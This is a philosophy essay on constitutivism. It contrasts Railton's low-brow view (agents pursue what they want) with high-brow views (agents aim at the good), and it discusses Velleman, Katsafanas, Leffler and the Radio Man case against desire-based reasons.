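# Low-brow and high-brow constitutivism: must agents pursue what they want, or the good?

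## What constitutivism says, and Railton's two versions of it

Constitutivism is a position in moral philosophy about the source of norms. Its defenders hold that anything that acts has certain aims, or falls under certain norms, because that is part of what it is to be an agent. In this literature, an agent is a being that does things for reasons, and the standard case is an adult human. The American philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman developed the best-known versions. Both draw a good deal on Kant, but they disagree about which aims or norms agency involves.

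The usual illustration comes from games. If a chess player slides her rook along a diagonal, she hasn't made a chess move at all, not even a bad one, because following the rules is part of making a chess move. Whether or not she likes the rule, it applies to her because she is playing chess. Nobody has to show her that some deep fact about the universe requires rooks to move along ranks and files.

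Chess also has an aim, and most constitutivists rely more on aims than on rules. Players as such are trying to checkmate their opponents, so a legal move that gives up the queen for nothing is still a chess move, but a bad one. Similarly, a constitutive aim is one that a thing must have to count as a belief, an action or an agent at all, and it also provides a standard for how well the thing does. This standard matters because a thing can fall short of it and still be subject to it. If breaking a norm always meant no longer being subject to it, nobody could violate the norm, which would make it a strange norm.

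Many ordinary kinds come with a standard for judging their members in this way. Davis (2016) discusses three examples that the philosopher Michael Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson: toaster, burglar and tennis player. Anyone who knows what a burglar is knows roughly what a good burglar is, and can call someone a good burglar without approving of burglary. Smith hopes that "agent" is the same sort of word.

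Leffler (2019) starts from the question "Why be moral?" and defines constitutivism by its answer, that features of agency explain why moral norms have authority over us. The rival answers all have problems. If moral facts simply exist, unlike anything the sciences study, it is hard to see how anyone comes to know them. The American philosopher Peter Railton, in a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), calls causal contact with such facts "intolerably odd". He identifies moral facts with natural ones instead, and accepts that a perfectly rational agent may then have no reason to do what morality requires. Constitutivists want to avoid both problems with norms that bind every agent and depend only on what it is to act.

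They also hope to stop a regress. As Cullity and Gaut (1997), in *Introduction*, observe, one can ask of any supposed principle of practical reason what justifies treating it as one. If the answer cites a further principle, the question comes back. But if a norm is part of acting, then a person who sits down to decide whether to comply with it is already doing something that falls under it. (Critics reply that she might not care about being an agent, which is a large topic of its own.)

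### Hypothetical and non-hypothetical reasons

A hypothetical reason is a reason that an agent has only because of an end she happens to have. Someone who wants to catch the 8.15 train has a reason to leave the house at eight, but she loses that reason if she stops wanting to catch the train. Railton (1997) introduced the low-brow and high-brow labels in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, where he defines non-hypothetical reasons as reasons "not dependent upon contingent ends of the agent". He thinks reasons for belief appear to be non-hypothetical, since two people with the same evidence seem to have the same reasons whatever their goals, and he asks whether any reasons for action are like this.

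The standard example is Hume's "sensible knave", who keeps his word when it benefits him and cheats when it doesn't. In Railton's 1986 essay, the knave understands what justice is and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, then asks, "But what is that to me?" If all reasons are hypothetical, he has made no mistake. Anyone who thinks he still has a reason to be just must appeal to a non-hypothetical reason and explain where it comes from.

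Velleman opens *The Possibility of Practical Reason* with the two premises of a short argument that no such reason exists. The first is that reasons for someone to do something must be considerations that would sway him toward doing it if he thought about them rationally. The second is that the only considerations that can sway someone toward an action are those that present it as a way of getting something he wants, or would want if he knew he could get it. Together, these premises seem to make every reason depend on a want.

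Thomas Nagel replies that "all reasons start from desire" does not follow from "all motivation involves desire", and Cullity and Gaut think his reply succeeds as far as it goes. I may come to want to help a stranger because I see that she is in pain. That desire is part of my motivation, but it came from my recognising the reason, so it cannot be what made her pain a reason. This leaves non-hypothetical reasons possible but does not show that there are any. Cullity and Gaut put the burden of proof on those who believe in such reasons, though they add that Kant's question about justification can also be put to those who deny them.

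"Non-hypothetical" can describe either a norm or the reasons that the norm gives people, and the two are easily confused. The instrumental principle, for example, requires people to take the means they believe necessary to their ends, or else give up the ends. The norm itself is non-hypothetical because it applies even to someone who has no interest in being efficient. But the reasons it gives her are hypothetical, because what she must do to comply depends entirely on her ends. A poisoner can comply as well as a doctor. Cullity and Gaut hold that any sensible theory must accept the instrumental principle as a non-hypothetical norm, including the theories of neo-Humeans, who think that all an agent's reasons depend on her actual motives. The dispute is over whether any further norms give agents reasons regardless of what they want.

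### The low-brow and the high-brow view

A constitutivist's chances of finding such norms depend on how much she takes agency to involve, and Railton's two versions differ on this. On the low-brow view, agents as such pursue what they want, and wanting something need not involve seeing it as good. On the high-brow view, agents as such aim at some particular end, which in the standard version is the Good.

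Railton calls low-brow agents "Humean individuals" and says they "exemplify agency even though they do not by their nature 'aim at' the good". *Reasons for Action* (Esterhazy 2013) quotes this passage and the ones around it, which make clear that Humean individuals look into causes and effects, form beliefs about means, weigh one desire against another, form intentions and respond to rules, rather than simply acting on impulse. A fish that swims to the surface because it is hungry does none of this, but a child who comes downstairs and explains "I'm hungry" is already partway to being such an agent.

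He illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Jean Hampton. Two children have begged all week to go to the beach, and both hate long car rides. When the day comes, the boy refuses to get into the car, and his parents have to carry him there and buckle him in while he thrashes. His sister complains loudly, then climbs into her seat and sulks. Railton says neither child needs to have judged that a day at the beach would be good. But the girl's desires "function as end-setting", meaning that she treats the beach as a goal, sees the ride as the way to get there, and puts up with it. Railton thinks this is enough to make her an agent. Esterhazy doubts that anyone can treat a thing as an end without seeing some good in it.

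If Railton is right about the girl, a constitutivist can establish something from very modest assumptions. According to Cullity and Gaut, who edited the volume containing the 1997 essay, Railton shows that the low-brow view gives instrumental reasoning a kind of non-hypothetical grounding, because someone who asks why she should bother about means to her ends undermines her own question. But the low-brow view gives no grounds for criticising the ends themselves, so if the girl wanted above all to torment her brother, she need not be defective as an agent.

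High-brow constitutivists claim that every agent aims at the Good. If that is right, someone with rotten ends is failing by a standard she took on just by acting, which answers the knave's question, "What is that to me?" But this premise is much harder to believe of every agent than the low-brow one. Much of the dispute is about this tradeoff, since a less demanding account of agency is more plausible as an account of all agents, but less follows from it.

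The division is older than the labels. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, names Hobbes and Hume as the best-known early critics of the idea that people desire things as good. Hobbes held that a man "calleth good" whatever he desires, and that he calls it good because he desires it, rather than desiring it because he thinks it good. Hume held that a passion "contains not any representative quality". On his account, a desire is not an opinion about its object, so it cannot be mistaken about the object's value.

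Hume is close to the low-brow view only in his psychology. He was not a constitutivist, and on Cullity and Gaut's reading he did not believe in reasons for action at all. He thought reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, so someone who wants an end, knows the means and cannot be bothered to take them does nothing contrary to reason. Present-day neo-Humeans who accept the instrumental principle disagree with him on this point.

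On the other side, Plato seems to argue in the *Protagoras* that nobody willingly passes up what he knows to be good. Aquinas also held that whatever people want, they want as something good. Kant called this idea an "old formula of the schools" and thought it was beyond doubt, at least where reason guides the will. But Plato and the Aristotelians think that things are good before anybody chooses them and that we use reason to recognize this, whereas Kantians think a thing is good because a rational agent could choose it. When Kantians say that agency has high-brow commitments, they usually mean a commitment to a principle, such as acting only in ways that one could will everyone to act, and only in a looser sense an aim at the Good.

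### Three readings of "agents aim at the good"

The phrase "aim at the good" covers at least three claims, of very different strength:

- Guise of the good: whoever acts intentionally sees the action or its object as good in some way.
- Good as the standard: an action is correct only if what the agent pursues is in fact good.
- Shared end: all agents have one and the same substantive end.

Tenenbaum explains the first two by analogy with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining takes it to be true that it is raining, and Tenenbaum calls truth the formal object of belief. Truth is also the formal aim of belief, because the belief is correct only if it is raining. Some defenders of the guise of the good think that goodness is both the formal object and the formal aim of action. However, the analogy does not help with the shared end, because nobody infers from the fact that all believers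 aim at truth that there is one proposition they all believe.

Now take a miser who hoards gold coins. He counts them every evening, never spends one, and wants nothing else nearly as much.

The miser can easily see what he pursues as good. He finds the coins beautiful, or they make him feel safe, or he thinks that having a lot of gold is a fine thing. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "let's face it, a square", who does nothing on purpose unless he regards it as desirable. The miser is a square in this sense, and so is nearly anyone pursuing nearly any end, provided she can say something for it. Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what it is to see an end as good. Joseph Raz takes it to be a belief that the action has some good in it. Others think that intending a thing is itself a way of holding it to be good, much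 as believing is a way of holding something true, so no separate judgement is needed. The miser sees his end as good on either account. The guise of the good constrains how an agent must regard her ends, but it rules out hardly any ends.

If the standard is the good, the miser can be wrong. He is still an agent when he wants coins above everything, but if a heap of gold is not worth having for its own sake, his hoarding falls short in the way a false belief does. Whether he is mistaken depends on what goodness is. If things are good independently of anyone's choosing them, he may well be. But Cullity and Gaut note that neo-Humeans typically take what is valuable for an agent to be whatever he would value after rational reflection. On that view, a miser who still loved his coins after such reflection would not be mistaken.

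Only the shared end implies anything about what the miser wants. If every agent as such aims at the flourishing of rational beings, then the miser does too, however little it shows, and his hoarding must either serve that end or conflict with an aim he already has. If he has no such aim, he is not an agent. The shared end need not be a moral one, and Velleman's candidate for the aim of action is, roughly, to behave in a way that makes sense to oneself. But it does need content. Aquinas said that everyone desires a last end, but allowed that some people look for it in riches and others in pleasure. The miser can share an end with so little content and still keep all his money.

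The weakest claim, that each agent aims at something she sees as good, does not entail the strongest, that there is one thing, the Good, at which every agent aims. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a mother does not entail that one woman is everyone's mother. A philosopher who thinks all agents share an end has to argue for that separately, because evidence that people always see some point in what they do does not support it.

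The labels make it easier to slide between the claim that agents aim at what they judge good and the claim that all agents share an end. When Cullity and Gaut summarise Railton's high-brow claim, they describe an agent who aims at "what one judges to be good", and the miser does that. Esterhazy goes further and uses "High Brow" for the guise of the good alone, the view that acting intentionally requires seeing one's object as good or desirable. That view is reasonable, and Esterhazy defends it at length. But even if it is true, the miser could go on pursuing only money, whereas on a high-brow view that gives all agents a shared end, he would have something else to want.

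## The believer who ignores evidence, and the search for an aim of action

Railton starts with belief to examine whether all agents share an end, and he gives two reasons. First, action involves belief, since people act on what they take to be true. Second, non-hypothetical reasons, which cause much trouble in the theory of action, seem to him "well domesticated" in the theory of belief.

Suppose a man says he believes that his brother is innocent of a burglary. When a friend brings up the fingerprints on the safe, he answers, "I believe it, but whether it is true is of no interest to me." A stubborn believer would say that the police planted the fingerprints, or that his brother used to work in the building, because he would still think he had to explain them. This man doesn't seem to believe that his brother is innocent, though he may hope so or have resolved to stand by him in public.

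### What makes an attitude a belief

Velleman explains what is missing by comparing belief with similar attitudes. Believing something, unlike wanting it, involves taking it to be so already, but so does assuming or imagining it. The brother's lawyer may assume for the sake of argument that his client is innocent, and a novelist who reads about the case may imagine that he is. For the time being, both treat his innocence as a fact. Velleman calls this accepting a proposition, and he thinks that belief, assumption and imagination all involve it, but for different purposes. The lawyer accepts the proposition to see what follows from it, and the novelist does so for pleasure. Someone who believes it accepts it in order to get the truth right, which means accepting it if and only if it is true.

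He borrows an example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Two men imagine assassinating the prime minister, and both picture Lord Salisbury as the victim. One wrongly believes that Salisbury is prime minister, while the other knows he isn't and makes that part up. Their mental images could be identical, but only the first man has made a mistake, because only he was trying to be correct about who holds the office.

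Velleman thinks belief has an aim, but he denies that it is a project a person takes on. On his view, an attitude aims at the truth if the cognitive mechanisms that produce and revise it have the function of tracking the truth, whatever the person herself cares about.

The man's remark has two readings. He may mean that he doesn't care whether his belief is correct. Many beliefs are like that. I may believe that my building has sixty-one stairs and not care if I have miscounted. He may even avoid the newspapers because he wants to go on thinking his brother innocent whatever the facts are. But avoiding them only makes sense if what he read there would change his mind, so his attitude is still a belief. Or he may mean that no evidence has any bearing on his attitude. In that case, Velleman thinks, it falls short of belief and is more like a fantasy.

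Shah and Velleman (2005) add in *Doxastic Deliberation* that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated for truth and as correct if and only if its content is true. This helps explain why the remark sounds so odd when the man says it himself, since he calls his attitude a belief but rejects the standard that applies to beliefs.

This leads almost directly to reasons that do not depend on anyone's goals. Evidence indicates the truth, so it is relevant to anyone forming a belief on the matter. The brother's mother and the prosecutor want opposite things, but if they have the same evidence and background beliefs, they have the same reasons for thinking him guilty or innocent. Railton calls this "the usual view of things" and looks for a principled basis for it in considerations of the kind that Velleman calls constitutive. If that works, the mother has these reasons because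 she has a belief on the subject at all, regardless of what she hopes for.

The argument doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about everything, so someone who has never thought about the burglary isn't irrational for ignoring the fingerprints. Velleman makes the point with chess. An adult who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old still has to play, so reasons for sacrificing a pawn still apply to him, even if he intends to follow them badly. If he just pushes pieces around, he is no longer playing, as the child will complain. Reasons for sacrificing a pawn depend on an aim, but everyone in a position to sacrifice a pawn already has that aim.

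In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that belief has norms of its own. There are sound prescriptions about what to believe, but in his view they always come from general moral or personal values, or possibly aesthetic ones. If so, ignoring the fingerprints is perhaps wrong because it may let a burglar go free, or because the man will get hurt when he lends his brother money. Someone who agrees with Papineau can still accept that an attitude that no evidence could affect isn't a belief, but she will deny that anything follows about what the man ought to think. This is a serious objection to Railton's strategy, because he needs belief to supply a standard as well as a definition. If it supplies only a definition, he has nothing normative to carry over to action.

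### What could play the part of truth

The high-brow view follows the analogy with belief as closely as possible, holding that action aims at the Good as belief aims at truth. Someone deliberating about what to do usually seems to be asking which option is better, much as someone deliberating about what to think is asking what is true. A person who says "I'm doing it, but I see nothing good in it" can puzzle us somewhat as the brother does. If agents as such aim at the Good, then the fact that an action would be good is a reason for any agent to do it, just as the fingerprints are evidence for both the mother and the prosecutor.

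On the low-brow view, action aims at what the agent wants. Railton's Humean individuals support this view. We can correctly explain why such a person did something by citing her goals and how she balanced them, and it isn't obvious what an aim at the Good would add.

The low-brow answer has its own version of the man who ignores evidence. A woman wants tulips in the spring and knows that she has to plant the bulbs before the frost, but she asks why she should bother about means at all. Railton thinks this question undermines itself. If she wants to hear that attending to means will get her something she cares about, she is already treating the fact that something serves her ends as a reason to do it, which is the norm she claims to doubt. If no such answer could matter to her, it is hard to see how she has any ends at all, including the tulips. She can't disregard means in general and still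 be pursuing something, just as the man can't disregard truth and still believe.

This argument needs only the low-brow premise, so someone who rejects the high-brow claim can accept every step. James Dreier, writing in the same volume as Railton, uses this kind of argument against high-brow constitutivism. He holds that following the instrumental norm is a condition of having practical reasons at all, and that no moral norm has this status.

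Railton doesn't regard even the low-brow result as entirely non-hypothetical. As Cullity and Gaut report, he thinks that the justification of the instrumental norm still depends on its surviving reflective equilibrium, the process in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The outcome depends partly on the principles and judgements people start with, and some of these are hypothetical. So the woman cannot coherently demand a further reason to care about means, but this doesn't show that someone who started with no principles or judgements would accept the norm. I think this is a sensible concession, because an argument that a question makes no sense relies on judgements about what does make sense.

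### Why "the good" may be no aim at all

Velleman makes a different complaint, that the high-brow answer may not name an aim. He distinguishes between the formal and substantive objects of an enterprise. A formal object is one that we can state only by using the idea of being the object of that enterprise. Winning is the formal object of a competitive game, and the quarry is the formal object of a hunt. A substantive object is one that we can state in other terms, such as checkmate or a fox. He argues that every enterprise with a formal object must have a substantive one too. If I send you into the woods to hunt for "the quarry" and can tell you nothing more, you have nothing to look for. Similarly, nobody could win a game whose only rule was that you should try to win.

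(The word "formal" is a trap here. Tenenbaum calls truth the formal object of belief, while for Velleman truth is a substantive object, because we can say what it is for a proposition to be true without mentioning success in believing. He adds that philosophers who define truth as whatever inquiry will eventually settle on would make theoretical reasoning as empty as the game.)

Velleman argues that practical reasoning has many formal objects that look like substantive ones. "Figuring out what to do" is one example. Practical reasoning doesn't aim at just any action, so "what to do" must mean the right or privileged thing to do, and this doesn't specify which thing that is. "Rational action" is another example, because its definition is circular. A rational action, in the general sense, is one that competent practical reasoning would produce, and reasoning is competent if it is well suited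 to reaching its object, which was supposed to be rational action. Velleman compares this to teaching someone a game by telling her that the object is to make a competent showing.

The same problem arises for the claim that every action aims at the good. If "good" just means whatever an action aims at, the claim is true by definition, and a miser's coins are good because he pursues them. But then what counts as a reason varies with what each agent pursues, so the high-brow view becomes the low-brow one. If "good" means something independent of the agent's aim, the claim has content, but it implies that every action is well-intentioned. Velleman thinks people can act in ways they conceive of as bad.

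This dilemma is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to derive an aim shared by all agents from the bare idea of acting for reasons, but I don't think it refutes the high-brow view. A defender can say that "good" works like "true". On this view, what is good doesn't depend on what anybody aims at, and saying that agents aim at the good doesn't specify which things are good, just as saying that believers aim at truth doesn't specify which claims are true. Velleman could reply only by pressing the cases of people who knowingly pursue what is bad, so the objection to the high-brow view depends mostly on those cases.

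### Velleman's own candidate

Velleman still wants a substantive aim that makes someone an agent, because reasons that depended on this aim would apply to every agent. Without one, finding reasons that bind everyone would require naming some features of actions and declaring that people who don't care about them are irrational. He can't prove that nobody could justify such a declaration, but he expects that doing so would be "awfully hard".

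He argues that this aim must be one that a creature could have while it was merely behaving, and that would turn its behaviour into action. It therefore can't be an ordinary end, even one that includes all the others. To have an end is to see something as a possible object of one's actions, and only someone who is already an agent can do that.

Velleman finds the aim of action by comparing two catches. In the first, a child accidentally brushes a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you quite realise it is falling. In the second, an older child picks up the glass, calls "Here, catch!" and throws it, and you catch it on purpose. Both catches have the goal of keeping the glass from smashing, so having a goal isn't enough for what Velleman calls full-blooded action. Neither is hand-eye coordination, which the reflex also has. The first catch happened too fast for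 you to take control. Velleman compares action to work under management, where one activity is the work and another directs it. He proposes that action aims at conscious control of what one is doing, which he calls autonomy.

Velleman thinks a person can bring about an action by accepting that she will do it, whereas we usually find out about something because it has happened. Someone who wants to be in conscious control holds back from acting until she has accepted that she is going to act. Then the same inclination gives her an extra motive to go ahead, because doing what she expects to do keeps her in control. When you catch the glass on purpose, you already know that you will move your hand, and you move it because you know.

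This changes what a reason is. On the usual account, my desire to save the glass and my belief that I can save it by reaching out work as reasons by combining to move my hand. Velleman replies that the desire and the belief can do this in a reflex. He holds that my recognising that I want to save the glass is what works as a reason, because it lets me grasp what I would be doing if I reached out. (Elsewhere he speaks of behaving in a way that makes sense to oneself.) If even reasons that mention desires get their force from something other than those desires, perhaps considerations that don't mention desires can have the same force.

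Velleman calls these remarks "merely suggestive at best", and they leave two gaps. First, he says he is describing action at its fullest, not everything we ordinarily call action. Someone who absent-mindedly changes gear may be doing much less than this, so it isn't clear that everyone who acts has the aim. Second, he needs one inclination that all agents share, but a sceptic could suspect that different agents manage their behaviour in different ways. Even if Velleman is right on both counts, his proposal poses little problem for the miser, who can count his coins in full awareness of what he is doing and why. The proposal is high-brow in form, since it gives all agents the same aim, but this aim constrains their ends little more than the low-brow view does.

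### Katsafanas on activity and power

Paul Katsafanas draws on Nietzsche to try to derive more from the same strategy in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). Leffler (2016) sets out and attacks Katsafanas's argument in *The Foundations of Agency*. Katsafanas holds that a constitutive aim of action must be present in every action, so a single action without the aim is enough to refute the claim that it is constitutive.

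Katsafanas thinks that action has two constitutive aims. The first is agential activity, the agent's own contribution to producing what she does. Activity comes in degrees and depends on whether the agent would still approve of her action if she knew more about her motives. Suppose a nurse volunteers for the Christmas shift and approves of doing so. Her action is in what Katsafanas calls equilibrium if she would still approve after learning that she mainly wanted to avoid her sister, but not if she would then be ashamed of it.

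The second aim Katsafanas proposes is power. To will power, in his sense, is to seek out and overcome resistance while pursuing some end, as someone does in learning to play the guitar. It doesn't mean dominating people or commanding resources. He argues for this aim from the nature of drives. Hunger, for example, has a meal as its object, but the meal only gives the drive an occasion to express itself, and the hunger soon returns. Because drives aim at their own continued expression, he thinks, actions that spring from them aim at meeting and overcoming resistance. He also claims that all human actions spring from drives, which would make power an aim of everything we do. As support, he cites evidence that people are most satisfied by activities that are challenging but within their abilities.

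Katsafanas combines the two aims. Agents approve or disapprove of their actions in light of their values, and he uses the aim of power to test those values. On his view, someone should discard a value that conflicts with seeking and overcoming resistance. If this worked, a constitutivist could criticise what people value, not only how they pursue it.

Leffler offers several counterexamples to the account of activity. A mugger shoots at a man's head and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits him. The mugger would go on approving of the shot however much he learned about it, so it counts as fully active, although he hit the man by luck. I think Katsafanas has a decent answer to this case. Activity is supposed to measure what the agent contributes to her action, and the ricochet affects the result. Leffler's other cases are harder to answer. In one, a person watches her thoughts and desires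 go by and never engages with them, yet approves of whatever they lead her to do. She is in equilibrium, but she seems to be a spectator of her own life. In another, if a politician or a priest planted the values by which someone approves of her actions, her approval is a poor sign of control. Leffler adds that a successful religious ascetic seems to have great control over himself, although his values are the kind that power is supposed to rule out.

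Power is a less plausible aim of action. When someone watches a sitcom or chats with a friend, any resistance seems to be a nuisance. Katsafanas replies that there is always some resistance, since even following a programme takes attention. But Leffler points out that a shelf meets resistance in holding up a book, and no one would say that the shelf aims at resistance. Meeting resistance therefore doesn't show that an action aims at it. Katsafanas also argues that small actions belong to larger ones. Someone moves a pen across a page in order to write a text, and the writing may well be a challenge that a drive has led her to seek. Leffler agrees that she moves the pen in order to write, but he doubts that such a drive is involved, since an ordinary desire to have written the text explains the same movements. He also finds the evidence about satisfaction too weak, because it shows at most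 that some processes satisfy people in this way. I think he is right about all of this. If I want to have written the text, you can expect me to overcome any obstacles, but not to be disappointed if there are none.

### A Humean route to the same destination

Leffler's alternative begins with a low-brow psychology, on which every action requires a suitably related desire and belief, and agents also have rational dispositions that link such states. This psychology does not specify what anyone desires. He then adds two claims that Michael Smith made well known. The first is that what a person has reason to do depends on what an ideally rational version of her would want or do. The second is that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something will come to want to do it.

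Suppose that to be ideally rational, an agent must have certain desires that outweigh all her others. Then those desires settle what everyone has most reason to do, whatever they actually want. If the desires have even slightly moral content, everyone has weighty moral reasons. Smith tries to derive these desires from what an agent needs to keep reasoning well. Leffler prefers to say that a requirement of rationality demands them directly, but he leaves open whether there is any such requirement. He associates Dreier with a more modest Humean constitutivism, which stops at the instrumental norm.

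Leffler argues that the view can do what Katsafanas wanted his own to do. On this view, real agents can be closer to the ideal or further from it, and reasons differ in weight because the ideal agent's desires differ in strength. But the important work remains, because the moral conclusion comes entirely from the theory's account of the ideal agent. In his later thesis, Leffler calls himself "now explicitly a Humean" and says he still relies on this basic strategy.

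### How far belief and action are alike

We can test the analogy by looking for a remark about action that is strange in the same way as the remark about the innocent brother. "I'm doing this, but whether it's good is of no interest to me" isn't nearly as strange. A teenager peeling the label off a bottle might say it, and so might someone in a foul mood. "I'm trying to get this, but whether I get it is of no interest to me" is much closer to the original. This favours the low-brow view, though not decisively. The teenager may find that peeling the label relieves his boredom, and a defender of the guise of the good will say that he sees at least that much good in it. But that defence doesn't establish an end that he shares with other agents.

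Truth also rules out conflicting answers in a way that goodness does not. The brother can't be both innocent and guilty, so at most one of the two beliefs is correct, whether the mother or the prosecutor holds it. Now suppose two friends get the same job offer in Lisbon and know all the same facts. One takes the job because she wants to live by the sea, and the other turns it down because he wants to stay near his parents. Neither need have made a mistake. A high-brow constitutivist can allow for this in two ways. She can say that several incompatible choices are good, but then the friends' wants settle which one each picks, because the standard does not. Or she can say that what is good for each friend depends on what that friend wants, but then she has conceded a good deal to the low-brow view.

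While the man is trying to work out whether his brother did it, he can't weigh the comfort of thinking him innocent against the fingerprints. But people weigh unlike considerations all the time when deciding what to do. This difference is awkward for a proposal like Katsafanas's, on which power gives agents some reasons and their other values give them more. According to Leffler, Katsafanas expects power to outweigh other motives in the long run because it is present in every action and they usually reinforce it. Truth doesn't have to outweigh other aims, because none compete with it in settling what to believe.

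These differences make it harder to find a high-brow aim for action by analogy with belief, but they don't affect Railton's claim about belief itself. Even agents who only pursue what they want have to act on beliefs, so they have some reasons that don't depend on their ends. If a test shows that one of the miser's coins is brass, he has a reason to believe it is brass, however much he wants it to be gold, but he has no reason yet to want anything other than gold.

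## The man who turns on every radio, and whether wanting gives a reason

If asked why he should look for more gold, the miser will probably say that he wants it. Most people accept answers like this, and many philosophers accept a general principle behind them, that wanting to do something is enough to give a person some reason to do it. Esterhazy calls this principle Sufficiency and treats it as a core commitment of Humean theories of reasons. The claim is modest because other reasons can outweigh the one a desire gives. A man walking by a river has some reason to stay out of it if he wants to keep dry, but he has a much stronger reason to jump in if he sees someone drowning.

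One argument for Sufficiency compares two customers in an ice-cream parlour who are alike except that one wants strawberry and the other doesn't. Only the first seems to have a reason to buy it, so her desire must give her the reason. Esterhazy replies that the customers also differ in what they can expect to enjoy, and the first customer's reason may come from the expected pleasure. To test Sufficiency properly, we need a want that brings no pleasure and serves no further purpose.

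### Radio Man and the saucer of mud

In *Putting rationality in its place* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines being in "a strange functional state" that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Esterhazy retells the story with a man who walks down the street switching on the stereos in open parked cars, and calls him Radio Man. He gets no pleasure from this and expects none. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stress that his behaviour depends on what he believes, so it isn't a reflex. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives.

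Quinn concludes that Radio Man has no reason to turn on the radios, even when he would lose nothing by it. The state that disposes him to turn them on may causally explain why he reaches for the dial, but it "does not make the act sensible". Quinn doesn't say whether this state is a desire, because he isn't sure.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already described someone who announces, "I want a saucer of mud." A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. As Gosling explains in *Desirability Characterisations*, Anscombe thinks a series of questions of the form "Why do you want that?" has to end in an answer that presents the thing as desirable, after which there is no point in asking again. If the man says the mud will soothe his eczema, we understand him, even if he is wrong about that. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes Anscombe's condition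 that what the man has in mind must be "one of the many forms of good", and health is one. But if he says he just wants some mud and there is nothing more to it, Anscombe doubts that we can understand him as wanting it.

Anscombe's case is therefore about what it takes to want something, while Quinn's is about what it takes to have a reason.

### Desire as a disposition

Both cases challenge a very common theory. Lauria and Deonna (2017) write in *The Nature of Desire* that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that a desire is essentially a state that motivates. They call this the main dogma about desire and contrast it with an evaluative conception, at least as old as Aristotle, on which to desire something is to represent it as good in some way.

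Hume mostly described desires as feelings. That fits a sudden craving for chocolate, but it fits less well with wanting to save for retirement, which hardly feels like anything. Michael Smith adds that people are often wrong about what they want, but hardly ever about feelings such as a headache. Motivational theorists have therefore usually identified desires with dispositions to behave in certain ways.

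An early version comes from Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), which starts from the behaviour of animals. A hungry animal becomes restless, sniffs about and moves toward food until it has eaten, and then it settles down. Russell calls such a series of actions a behaviour-cycle. He uses "discomfort" for the property of setting off a cycle, and "pleasure" for the property of the mental occurrences in which the cycle ends. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, and Russell says that the animal desires this result while the cycle is under way. He thinks the basic element in desire is "a push, not a pull", meaning that discomfort drives the animal away from its present state, and no picture of something better has to attract it.

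Russell extends this to people. In his view, a conscious desire is a desire of the same kind together with a true belief about its purpose, and people can easily get the purpose wrong. Suppose a man paces all evening. He thinks he wants something to eat, but eating doesn't help, and he settles down only after phoning his daughter. On Russell's theory, he wanted to talk to her.

Esterhazy objects that an automatic supermarket door also fits Russell's pattern, since it starts moving under a customer's weight and stops once open, yet nobody thinks the door has reasons. This objection isn't decisive, because Russell's cycles begin with a mental occurrence and doors have none. Esterhazy has a better example, in which a smoker feels restless, finds that his packet is empty, walks to the shop, buys another and lights up. From Russell's theory we can work out what he wants and what he is likely to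 do. But the smoker can say, without confusion, "I always do this, but I have no justification for it." It's hard to see how he could sensibly say that if the disposition were itself a reason.

Beliefs play a larger role in Smith's 1994 theory. He holds that to want something is to have a set of dispositions to act in different ways under different conditions, which include one's other desires and one's beliefs about means. Someone who wants coffee will go to the kitchen if she thinks there is some in the tin, and to the café if she thinks the tin is empty. Smith also uses dispositions to distinguish desires from beliefs. Her belief that the tin is full tends to disappear when she looks inside and sees that it isn't, whereas her desire for coffee tends to persist and lead her to get some. A desire doesn't have to come with feelings, and the definition doesn't require seeing anything as good,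 so Radio Man seems to want to turn on radios in Smith's sense.

### From the radios to High Brow

Esterhazy takes the case to show what is wrong with low-brow theories of desire generally. We can set out the argument like this:

1. A disposition to turn on radios, however many beliefs about means it works through, does not by itself make turning them on intelligible or give Radio Man a reason to do it.
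2. If he saw something good in turning them on, that would make his action intelligible and give him a reason.
3. So desires that give reasons involve an evaluation of their objects.

Esterhazy supports the first premise by appealing to our sense that Radio Man's state is arbitrary and cut off from the rest of what he cares about. Smith's extra complexity does not help, because a complicated psychological fact about someone is still only a fact about what he tends to do. The second premise is close to Quinn's own diagnosis, that Radio Man does not think turning on radios "leads to something good". If he found the glow of a dial beautiful, he would still be eccentric, but we could see the point of his behaviour.

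The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone, since something other than an evaluation might turn a disposition into a reason. Smith later suggested that Radio Man lacks a disposition to like it when the radios are on. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks any feeling of attraction to turning them on. They distinguish being attracted to something from liking it when it comes, since a person can long for retirement and then find it dull. They also distinguish attraction from compulsion, because an irresistible urge to vomit doesn't present vomiting in a positive light.

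Smithies and Weiss give two arguments that such feelings can give reasons without any belief about what is good. Hungry infants and animals have a reason to look for food, although they lack the concepts that such a belief requires. And Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck believes that morality requires him to turn Jim in. Smithies and Weiss also attack the second premise. They think that if Radio Man came to believe, quite irrationally, that turning on radios had some value, he would have no more reason to do it than before.

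A defender of the high-brow argument can answer that attraction is already a way of seeing something as good. Smithies and Weiss come close to agreeing when they say that a feeling of attraction presents its object in a positive light. But this answer makes the conclusion much weaker, since a hungry dog would then see its dinner as good. Esterhazy can't accept that, because he holds that human beings are the only known agents in the full sense, since they are the only known users of concepts.

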